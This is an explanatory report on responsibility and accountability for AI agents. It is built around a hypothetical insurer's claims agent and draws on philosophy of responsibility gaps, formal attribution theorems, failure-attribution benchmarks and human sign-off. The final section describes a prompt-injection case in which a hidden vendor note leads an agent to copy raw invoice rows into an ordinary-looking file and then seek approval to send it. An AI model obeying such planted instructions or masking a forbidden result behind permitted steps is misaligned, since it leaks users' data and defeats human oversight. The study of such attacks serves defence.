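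Alder could run the agent on a few dozen unclear claims, ask several managers what the agent should have done, and send the cases on which they disagree to the head of claims for a ruling. The most useful result would be a list of the questions that nobody at Alder had yet answered. Each ruling would become a written rule that the next test could check.

Until those rulings exist, the agent should usually ask. But both benchmarks can score whether an agent asks even when no human answers. In AuthorizationBench, a language model played the principal. In DelegationBench, whenever an agent ended a task with a question, the experimenter sent a fixed reply, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent used the proposed tool after 117 of the 120 questions that a simple yes could settle. Birch's approval script does almost the same job, and no one there has to explain the payments.

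## If nobody could foresee what a system did, is anyone responsible?

Suppose Alder, the well-run insurer, has set clear limits for its claims agent, tested it and dealt with the results. The agent then pays nine forged invoices from the same builder, each for a little under $10,000. Each payment is within the agent's authorization scope. The manager never sees the claims, because the rules don't require her to, and the engineers who trained the model have never heard of the builder. Nobody predicted that this kind of forgery would work.

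Some philosophers would call this a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. They have argued for more than twenty years about whether such gaps exist. Much of the dispute depends on what people could have foreseen, and running a model on test cases is one way to find out how it is likely to behave.

### Control and foresight

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified takes responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their own house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. In both cases, the responsible party is whoever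 had control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose between alternatives.

Matthias thought that machines that learn would break this arrangement. In one of his examples, the elevators in an office tower learn from the traffic in the building. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented the delay. Even if a mathematician proved that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors along the way.

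Neural networks make the problem worse, because programmers don't write out the information a network learns. The network stores it in many numerical weights, and Matthias thought people could discover it only indirectly, by feeding in test patterns and observing the outputs. If the network keeps learning while in use, the results of such an output test soon go out of date.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

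1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
2. Nobody can predict or control some of the things that a learning machine does.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for those things.
4. People's sense of justice still demands that somebody be responsible.
5. Therefore there is a responsibility gap.

Matthias leaves the fourth step mostly implicit, but without it there is only an accident, and he accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a rover on Mars by radio, with each signal taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm, society bears the loss. He needs a reason to treat the elevator differently. He thought modern societies could not do without learning machines, so he wanted morality and law to adapt to them.

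The argument fits a claims agent only in part. The weights of a rented language model normally stay fixed until the provider replaces it, so Alder's test results should stay valid longer than the elevator company's. But the claims keep changing, and nobody can predict the agent's next payment just by inspecting the weights.

### Programmer, officer and machine

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. Its AI has calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial for the aircraft's attack.

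- The programmers may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. In any case, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares them to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer took a risk by sending the weapon out, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will miss. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer doesn't control the choice.
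- The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it, which for Sparrow means that it could suffer. He doubts that any machine ever will.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because in a just war someone must be responsible for the deaths. An army could insist on blaming the officer, but it would risk punishing a person for something they could not control.

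Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions without being mature enough to answer for them. The adult who gives the order doesn't fully control those decisions. Unlike Matthias, Sparrow doesn't think unpredictability is the main problem, since a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. Showing that the aircraft chose lawful targets 99.9 percent of the time would therefore not answer his argument. But the argument also requires a machine that decides for itself in a demanding sense, and he took no position on how far any weapon would do so, though he thought the weapons of 2007 were still more like artillery.

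Some writers look for responsibility in the army rather than in the weapon. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to settle who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* suggests a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This somewhat weakens Sparrow's objection, because a volunteer has less reason to complain of unfairness. But volunteering gives that person no more control over the machines. If Alder declared that its head of claims was responsible for every payment, it would matter a great deal whether the head of claims could also change the limits or switch the agent off.

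### Four gaps instead of one

A person can be responsible in one sense of the word but not in another. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) therefore splits the problem into four.

| Gap | What is missing | How AI can contribute | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Unpredictable behavior and many contributors give each person a legitimate excuse | An avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
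| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | The people who use a system can't follow how it reaches its results | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public officials' explanations to a forum | Discretion moves from officials to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms | Contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the welfare systems of some US states |
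| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfill it | New roles come with unclear duties, too little training or pressure to look away | A manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that limiting her product's harm is not her job |

Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that learning machines made the culpability gap more visible but did not create it, since large bureaucracies have always been able to cause harm for which no individual deserves the blame. The other three gaps have even more to do with organizations. Even an ordinary database that does no learning can shift decisions from a caseworker to a software contractor.

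The split also shows that there can be accountability without blame. Perhaps nobody at Alder deserves blame for the nine forged invoices, but the head of claims can still tell the regulator what the firm knew about the agent, why it let the agent pay small claims on its own and what it has changed since. The regulator can question those answers and impose consequences, so all three stages of Bovens's definition are present, and none of them requires that anyone foresaw the forgeries.

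### Carelessness and accidents

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that anyone has described a clear case of a culpability gap. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted exactly what it would do, but nobody would excuse her for that, because she should have taken more care. Königs concludes that a gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious.

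So people who believe in a responsibility gap have to find conduct that would deserve blame if an ordinary machine had caused the harm, but doesn't because the machine was autonomous. Such conduct is hard to find, because careless conduct deserves blame in both cases and careful conduct usually deserves none in either.

*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) reaches a stronger conclusion, that there are no responsibility gaps. Some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame. In other cases, somebody is indirectly to blame. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car but could have decided not to drink. With machines, the earlier mistake can be made by someone other than the operator. In an example from *Artificial agents* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2024), a mechanical failure injures a worker at an industrial plant. The staff running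 the machine have an excuse, because it was the job of the safety officers and managers to install the missing safety measures.

In Alder's case, this would mean examining decisions made before the nine payments. Somebody may have decided not to check builders against a public register, or not to review a sample of small claims. If a careful insurer would have done those things, that person shares the blame. If not, the payments were an accident, and Alder bears the loss.

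The best reply is that nobody yet knows what a careful insurer would have done. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers have standards of reasonable care for bridges, but whether anyone can write them for AI is in dispute. They cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who pointed out that the law's usual assumptions about what a defendant should have foreseen may not fit systems with emergent behavior.

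This reply makes it harder to say who was careless. But a regulator or an industry body can supply the missing standard, even if it takes years, so its absence doesn't show that responsibility is impossible in principle. The critics are less convincing when the harm results from many small contributions. Königs sets those cases aside. If twenty people at three companies each fell slightly short, blame in proportion to each person's fault might look absurdly small beside the damage.

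### Is the idea of a gap coherent?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but nobody can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to assign it, and nobody can have a reason to do something impossible. So whenever blame is fitting, someone can be blamed, which contradicts the second half of the definition.

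The argument seems valid, but it depends on how "responsibility gap" is defined. In 2016, the legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap", which Königs reports is a mismatch between people's desire for retribution and the absence of anyone who deserves it. Such a gap involves no contradiction, because people often want things they can't have. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that other definitions can be useful. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the traditional concept with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

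Hindriks and Veluwenkamp say a machine has a "control gap" if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. In practice, this means it exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable for a machine of its kind. Designers, manufacturers and regulators then have a duty to close the gap, for example through safety engineering or human control.

This framing is more practical because it focuses on what people can do before anyone gets hurt. However, it is less useful to people harmed by a machine whose risk was acceptable. They may agree that nobody did anything wrong and still want someone to explain what happened.

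### Answering without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), rejects the assumption that responsibility always requires control and foresight. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a careful truck driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but if he said that the accident had nothing to do with him and drove on, most people would be appalled. The parents can demand that he explain what happened, acknowledge his part in it and assure them that he took care.

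Kiener argues that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they fulfilled the obligation. He calls this strict moral answerability. He starts from the idea that when someone fails to achieve the purpose of a duty, it becomes a duty to do the next best thing. After a fatal accident, that includes answering to the victim's family.

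When an AI system replaces the driver, then, many people are answerable rather than none. Engineers wrote the control software, a quality team simulated unusual conditions, compliance officers checked the vehicle against the standards, and designers decided which alerts the user would see. For Kiener, the difficulty is coping with so many answerable people. If all of them owe an answer, each can leave it to the others, and the family may get a dozen partial explanations.

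A defender of the gap could say that Kiener has changed the subject, because Matthias asked who deserves blame, and owing an answer is much less than deserving blame. That is a fair objection about culpability, but the AI principles discussed in this report mostly call for accountability, which is much closer to a duty to answer than to blame.

The causal part of Kiener's condition is less secure. A driver plainly causes a collision, but it is less obvious that a quality tester does. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, tries to base responsibility on the fact that a person has to start the machine. He imagines an automated car factory that one worker starts by pressing a button. If the factory builds the usual car, the worker can be held responsible for the product. If the robots detect that a part is missing and improvise a replacement, Calderonio concedes that blaming the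 worker for everything that follows may be too much. Pressing the button shows that a person was involved, but it does little to establish what that person owed to others.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, September 2026) gives a better answer for AI agents. It discusses an agent that handles a research leader's email, sorting dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every reply, the agent would save her no time, and if she only reviewed patterns afterwards, she would notice some harm too late. The paper proposes that, before the agent starts, she set out its rules, its values and when it should ask her, then inspect the results and revise the rules. She is answerable for what the agent does because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, even if she didn't foresee the particular email or do anything wrong.

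At Alder, the same reasoning points to whoever set the $10,000 limit and decided what the agent should do with small claims, provided that person had a real opportunity to understand and control the agent's settings. Someone who inherited the settings, didn't understand them and had no authority to change them would be answerable only formally.

### Correcting the machine

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that people can hold the machine itself to account. People hold one another to account partly by imposing sanctions, correcting bad habits and seeing that the other person improves. They can do much the same to an AI system, for example by retraining it after a mistake. If holding someone to account consists in practices like these, a machine doesn't have to suffer to be held to account.

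Tigard's proposal works well for systems that learn from correction, and it avoids hard questions about consciousness. But correcting something is not the same as getting an answer from it. Engineers adjust faulty brakes until they work, and nobody thinks the brakes have answered for the crash. A claims agent can at least produce an explanation, but if the explanation shows that its training data was poor, a person still has to answer for why that data was chosen.

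Sparrow would add that a sanction is punishment only if it hurts. The disagreement is partly about responsibility in general. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) connects the debate to an older one about how much "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude, matter to responsibility. Someone who thinks resentment is essential will find Tigard's practices hollow when the target is a machine.

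### Would a gap be bad?

Even if responsibility gaps exist, Königs sees little reason to worry about them. On his account, careless people can still be blamed, so people still have a reason to take precautions, despite the common fear that they would take fewer. He also doubts Sparrow's claim that killing enemies when nobody is responsible shows disrespect. He thinks a government could show respect in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence, and that the best way is to avoid killing civilians, which might require autonomous weapons.

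The argument about incentives is persuasive, provided that courts and managers can recognize carelessness. The argument about monuments is less persuasive, because Sparrow thought that grieving relatives should be able to find out who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were, and they can't learn either from a monument. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, also rejects the idea that people can recognize a gap without feeling pressure to close it.

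In 2016, Danaher worried that people who want retribution and can't get it may lose trust in the legal system or look for a scapegoat. Königs replies that the state can still punish careless people as a deterrent, and that it should not cater to the desire for retribution. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher later suggested that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option involves a serious moral loss, as when a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare a doctor the burden of making it.

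This idea is humane in some ways and may be right about blame, but it would be a poor reason to give up accountability. Somebody at the hospital has to decide to let the machine choose, and on what basis, and the patients' families could reasonably want to question that decision. An insurer could also abuse the idea by describing an ordinary refusal to pay as a tragic choice.

### What a model test could add

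If Matthias is right, some failures of accountability begin in the model. With testers' help, Alder could narrow the gap by choosing a model that is easier to predict and explain. If his critics are right, the nine payments resulted from people's choices, such as how many forgeries to try before launch and whether to have anyone review small claims. A model test would then mainly be evidence of how careful those people were.

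To assess culpability, it is useful to measure how foreseeable the agent's mistakes were. Suppose Alder had tested the agent on 300 forged invoices before launch, and it had rejected them all. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. If forgers send in 1,000 invoices a year, around ten could get through, or more if the real forgeries are better than the test ones.

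Matthias thought figures like these didn't help here. Even if 97 percent of elevators work within 1 percent of their best performance, he wrote, that doesn't rule out errors or answer the question of responsibility. Alder could not have learned from the test which invoices would fool the agent, but people rarely have that kind of foresight. A trucking company has to maintain its brakes even though it can't predict which accidents it will have next year.

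The test also affects what people can say in their defense. If the agent had paid 15 of the 300 forgeries and Alder had launched it without further checks, nobody who had read the results could claim the losses were unforeseeable. If Alder had never run the test, someone would have to decide whether a careful insurer would have run it, and examining the model could not answer that question.

With control gaps, too, testers can answer only part of the question. They can help estimate the risk *R*, although it also depends on the rest of the deployed system. For example, a lower limit in the payment tool would reduce *R* without any change to the model. Alder, its regulator and perhaps its customers have to settle the acceptable risk *R\**, because testers can't discover it by running the agent.

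Tests can also help with moral accountability by showing whether an agent's explanations are reliable. A tester could change one document at a time in a claim file and see whether the decision and the stated reasons change together. If the agent refuses claims from certain postcodes but always cites a missing receipt, the manager will unknowingly mislead customers by repeating that reason. These tests are imperfect.

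Kiener distinguishes giving an account of one's conduct from describing the causes of an event, so even a perfect explanation of the model would not be an answer in his sense. The truck driver doesn't need a theory of the accident to answer for it. Similarly, a doctor who can't explain how a system reached its diagnosis can still say why she relied on it, what she checked and what she will do now. She owes the patient that answer because of her role and their relationship. An output test can supply some of the facts she needs, but not the willingness to answer to the patient.

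Baum and colleagues list four kinds of failure: the principal can specify the wrong rules, the rules can lose their meaning in translation, the agent can fail to comply, or the principal can fail to inspect the results properly. An output test is good at finding failures of compliance and may also reveal a bad translation. It can't show that the rules were wrong unless somebody already knows what they should have been, and it can't show whether anyone inspects the results.

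The public accountability gap lies mostly outside the model, so an investigator would learn more about it from the contract for the system than from the model itself. A more explainable system would help an official justify refusing someone benefits. But if the contractor treats the system's workings as a trade secret, or nobody can say which of five agencies supplied the wrong data, the official still can't explain the decision to the applicant.

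Active responsibility is even less visible in the outputs. A bad test result might make a manager realize she has a duty to act, but only if it reaches her and she thinks reading it is part of her job.

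## Can shares of responsibility be calculated from facts about the agents?

Philosophers who disagree about responsibility gaps mostly agree that it matters who caused a harm and who could have foreseen it. Both look measurable. If a formula could turn these facts into shares of responsibility, a regulator could enter the facts about a bad payment and calculate each person's and AI agent's share. Accountability might then be computable from measurements of the people, the links between them, and the model.

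Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue in *The Accountability Horizon* that once AI agents are autonomous enough, nobody can divide responsibility for certain outcomes without breaking at least one of four basic rules.

### Feedback loops and four axioms

Their theorem concerns people and AI agents in a feedback loop, where each member's output influences the next member and the last influences the first. For example, a loop of three would form if Alder's claims agent proposed payments, a second AI agent screened them for fraud, the manager approved or refused them, and the claims agent adjusted its next proposals to her decisions.

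Each AI agent has two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that it does something outside the range its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's, and is 0 if the supervisor's beliefs determine them completely. Their product roughly measures how much of the agent's behavior is both unapproved and unpredictable. Let *Λ* be the lowest product among the AI agents in the loop.

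The four rules, or axioms, are:

- Attributability: only a party that had some causal effect on the outcome can have a share.
- Foreseeability bound: a party's share can't exceed the probability it could have given the outcome, knowing what it knew and did.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party's share must reach some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem is that if *Λ* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members in the smallest loop containing both people and AI agents, no division of responsibility satisfies all four. The proof has three steps:

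1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop. By attributability, everyone outside has a share of zero.
2. To foresee such an outcome, a member has to predict the AI agents, and their unpredictability limits everyone's foresight to 1 − *Λ*. By the foreseeability bound, no share can be larger than that, so the *n* shares total at most *n*(1 − *Λ*).
3. Completeness requires a total of 1. If *Λ* is above 1 − 1/*n*, then *n*(1 − *Λ*) is below 1, which is a contradiction.

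The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity. For Alder's loop of three, the threshold for *Λ* is about 0.667. If both AI agents score 0.9 on both kinds of autonomy, *Λ* is 0.81. The shares can then total at most 3 × 0.19 = 0.57, which leaves 0.43 of the responsibility that nobody can bear. If all the scores are 0.7, *Λ* is 0.49 and the limit is 3 × 0.51 = 1.53, so the bound no longer prevents the shares from totalling 1.

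These scores are extreme. Most insurers would not keep an agent for long if it went outside its supervisor's approval nine times in ten. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example, *Λ* is only 0.175, and in their financial trading example it is 0.621, just under the threshold. They conclude that above the threshold, an audit or oversight board can help only if it makes the agents less autonomous.

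They also generated 3,000 artificial collectives at random and found the shortfall exactly where the theorem predicts. This result was almost inevitable, because their program calculated the shortfall from the theorem's formula. They fairly describe the experiments as a check of internal consistency.

### A gap with only one person in it

The axioms can conflict even when no AI is involved. Suppose a hiker, alone on a hillside, rolls a boulder down for fun, knowing there is a 5 percent chance that it will hit a house, and it does. The foreseeability bound limits her share of responsibility to 5 percent, because that is the highest probability she could have given the outcome. Completeness requires the shares to total 100 percent, but nobody else was involved. Most people would say that she is fully responsible for the damage.

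Completeness does not allow any share of responsibility to go to luck, so she cannot bear 5 percent with luck accounting for the rest. The two axioms conflict whenever a harm was unlikely, even if the machinery is simple.

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that below the threshold a legitimate division always exists, and that systems without feedback loops stay governable at any level of autonomy. Their construction gives each party a share in proportion to its foresight, *fᵢ* / (*f₁* + … + *fₙ*). These shares all stay within the foreseeability bound only if the foresight values add up to at least 1. The hiker's share would be 0.05/0.05 = 1, twenty times her limit.

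The construction therefore needs a reason why the values must add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the NESS test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. But something can pass this test however unlikely the outcome looked beforehand. If Alder's three loop members each foresaw a 5 percent chance of a bad payment, their shares could total at most 0.15, even if both AI agents had autonomy scores of zero. So the positive half of the result fails for unlikely harms, which include most harms that lead to inquiries.

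The second step of the proof has the opposite problem with common harms. Suppose the loop at Alder overpays somebody in 90 percent of weeks. The manager can't predict what either agent will do next, but she knows from the ledger that an overpayment this week is about 90 percent likely. With *Λ* at 0.81, the theorem limits her foresight to 19 percent. That can't be right, because accurate forecasts have to match the actual frequency on average. A bound in the appendix includes the outcome's base rate, meaning how often it happens anyway, but the limit used in the proof leaves it out.

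A better rule would ask whether a party could foresee a serious risk of this kind of harm, without limiting its share of responsibility to the size of that risk. The hiker would then be fully responsible. But the impossibility would also largely disappear, because Alder's manager and its head of claims can know an agent's risks even when they can't predict its next move.

The formula has other strange consequences:

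- If Alder added three clerks to its loop of three, the limit at *Λ* = 0.81 would rise from 0.57 to 6 × 0.19 = 1.14, and the impossibility would vanish. Adding people usually makes it harder to find out who was responsible.
- AI agents can receive shares. With all scores at 0.7, the manager's share can't exceed 0.51, so at least 0.49 has to fall on software, which has no money and no job to lose. The theorem counts this as a successful division.
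- The head of claims, who set the $10,000 limit, is outside the loop. For the outcomes in the proof, the head of claims has no share, although a different limit might have prevented the payment.

The third consequence arises because the model covers one decision period, and how everyone decides is fixed before it starts. Most of what a regulator would ask about happened before that period.

### Liability that doesn't add up to one

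Suppose the loop wrongly refuses a valid claim for $14,000, with all the autonomy scores at 0.9. If compensation followed the shares, the manager would owe at most $2,660 and the two AI agents at most $5,320 between them. Nobody would owe the remaining $6,020. In practice, Alder owes the full amount under its contract with the customer. But Alder can't have a share in the model, because the model includes only individual people and AI agents.

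The law has several ways to make someone answer for a whole loss without calculating shares of foresight:

- Strict liability makes a party pay for certain harms even if it took reasonable care.
- Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, usually whether or not the employer foresaw them.
- Joint and several liability lets an injured person collect the full loss from any one of several wrongdoers, who can then ask the others to contribute.

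Whether these rules cover an AI agent's mistakes depends on the legal system, but they show that the law can compensate victims in full without the foreseeability bound or shares that add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability in support of completeness, because it leaves no part of the loss uncovered. This is an odd example, because if two defendants each owe the whole loss, their liabilities add up to 200 percent of it, although the victim can collect only 100 percent. Even where juries divide fault into percentages, they don't have to base the percentages on anyone's foresight.

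Tibebu and Shemtaga could reply that these rules settle who pays, not who is responsible. That is fair, but the duty to explain doesn't divide into shares either. If a regulator questions both the manager and the head of claims, each owes a full account of their own part and can't leave some of it for the other to supply.

They also accept that the result depends on assigning responsibility to individuals. The impossibility "dissolves entirely" if it is enough that the group as a whole had a causal path to the outcome. An insurance company is such a group, and courts already treat companies as single parties.

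### Who could have prevented it

Other research bases responsibility on power rather than foresight. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count someone as responsible for a bad outcome if they could have prevented it no matter what the people after them did. A responsibility gap is then a bad outcome that no single party could have been sure of preventing.

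Such gaps also arise without AI. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. The board decides first. Suppose it refuses, and the prisoner is executed and later turns out to be innocent. The board was not responsible in this sense, because the governor could have denied clemency even if the board had supported it. The governor was not responsible either, because the governor had no power to overrule the board's refusal.

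Many people would reasonably blame the board anyway, but the analysis does reveal a fault in the procedure. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) extends the analysis to who is responsible for the gap itself. In the clemency case, the board is responsible for the gap because a yes would have passed the final choice to the governor, who would then have been responsible for an execution. According to the paper, a gap in an organization often means that managers haven't assigned tasks in an accountable way.

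Alder would have the same gap if the fraud team and the manager both had to approve a large claim and the manager couldn't overrule the fraud team's refusal. Alder could close the gap by letting her overrule it. An investigator would find this problem in the approval rules, without running the model.

Alder could check its procedure by hand because it has only a handful of approvers, but large procedures are harder to check. Jiang and Naumov prove that when a procedure is written compactly as a logical formula, deciding whether it is free of gaps is Π₃-complete, so there is probably no efficient general method.

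A person who could have prevented a harm may still not be at fault for it. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle, a new driver, braked for a yellow light and was hit from behind by a truck. The truck was too heavy to stop in time, so only the uncle could have guaranteed that there would be no collision, by driving on. The definition therefore makes him the only responsible party, although he was trying to obey the law. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) distinguish people who caused an outcome, perhaps unknowingly, from those who knew enough to choose differently. They also use game theory to calculate degrees of responsibility. But the uncle would not have been at fault even if he had known more about trucks.

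### Finding the step that went wrong

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, engineers have the more modest aim of finding out which agent made the mistake, and at which step, so that they can fix it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) presents a benchmark for this, Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 systems. The paper defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and counts the earliest such error as the cause.

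Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. The best accuracy language models achieved in matching those labels was 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step.

Later results are much better, partly because the models are newer and partly because researchers organize the log before a model reads it. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) turns the log into a graph that shows which outputs later steps relied on, and lets the model explore it. On failures by automatically designed teams, Claude Opus 5 found the right step 46.4 percent of the time from the raw log and 55.2 percent with the graph. The older Claude Sonnet 4 gained much more, rising from 20.6 to 54.0 percent. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and traces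 the handoffs between agents backward. It also tests this method on LongRCA, a benchmark with much longer logs, which average 156 steps.

| Study | Test data | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, automatically designed teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, hand-designed team | 63.8% | 29.3% |
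| Luo and colleagues | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. For example, Luo and colleagues, unlike Bakish and colleagues, gave the model the correct answers to the Who&When tasks. Still, the progress on finding the step is large for a period of about eighteen months.

High scores on other data can mean very little. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always blaming the last step, without reading the log, was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on their data. They also replayed 596 failures of simulated customer service agents and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In the others, the agent had stopped with the job unfinished, and no step had made success impossible.

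Experts often disagree about the cause too. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three specialists marked every faulty step in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one. The paper attributes the disagreement to different ideas of the correct course. For example, one analyst may expect the agents to search the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting by writing code. The paper argues that several answers can be right at once, and that models score much higher on this task when the scoring allows for that.

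### What the log doesn't contain

Suppose the software works perfectly and finds that Alder paid a forged invoice for $9,000 because the fraud-screening agent accepted it at step 14. Rejecting the invoice would have prevented the loss, but the manager could also have prevented it by opening the file. She made no mistake by leaving it unopened, because Alder's rules don't require her to look at claims under $10,000. If the limit had been $5,000, the same log would show a mistake by the manager. The software can only identify errors by applying a norm, which comes from Alder or its regulator.

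Jiang and Naumov include a formula for the forbidden outcomes in their definition of a procedure. In a footnote, they say that the formula for the clemency case assumes either that the prisoner is innocent or that the death penalty is immoral. Their method can identify who had the power to prevent an execution, but someone has to decide first whether the execution was wrong.

A regulator would also need to know people's roles. The screening agent can't answer for its mistake at a hearing, so someone else has to. That might be the employee who chose the agent, the engineer who tested it, the head of claims or an outside supplier. Who has to answer depends on job descriptions and contracts, which could differ between two firms with identical logs.

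A formula can include roles and norms if people supply them. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a table that rates each party's responsibility for each harm along several dimensions, with each dimension weighted by importance. Alder could fill in such a table and calculate a score for everyone involved. But someone at Alder would have to choose the dimensions and weights, and the regulator could ask that person to justify them.

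## Does a human sign-off make a human accountable?

Organizations rarely calculate shares of responsibility. It is simpler to have a named person approve an action before it takes effect, so everyone knows whom to question afterwards. Alder does this for payments above $10,000. Suppose its claims manager approves a forged invoice for $14,000, and the log records her name and the time.

The record of an approved claim would look the same whether the reviewer had spent twenty minutes on the claim or clicked the button while talking to a colleague, and even if the payment would have gone out whatever she answered. It shows only that somebody used her account to approve the payment. Her approval was an informed decision only if she understood what she was approving and could have refused.

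Even a careless click can make her accountable in Bovens's sense, because Alder or its regulator can ask her to explain it and discipline her for it. But if she had no way to judge the claim, she won't be able to explain much, and the regulator would learn more from whoever gave her the job.

### What an approver needs

For the manager's sign-off to mean much, she needs at least five things:

- Information: the claim and its documents, and not only the agent's summary of them
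- Time: long enough to read them
- Competence: enough knowledge of claims, and of the agent's usual mistakes, to notice when something is wrong
- Authority: a refusal that stops the payment, and that she can give without getting into trouble for slowing things down
- Consequences: somebody who checks her approvals and will ask about the bad ones

Consequences can also discourage careful review. If Alder pays the manager a bonus for settling claims quickly, she has a reason not to look closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore recommends that nobody who gains from an approval should give it.

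### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

An approver can lack information even when the request she sees is accurate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the raw rows that the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

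In November 2026 Hossain and colleagues reported an experiment with 80 volunteers and four approval interfaces, each used by 20 people. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, six about legitimate actions and six about forbidden ones.

| Interface | What it showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
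| Exact action | The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The exact details, the user's original instructions and every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | The same facts as the log, organized around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the ledger shows, just above the buttons, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer has to decide whether that breaks the user's instructions.

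Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. After statistical adjustment, the ledger did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but this difference is uncertain, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with either interface.

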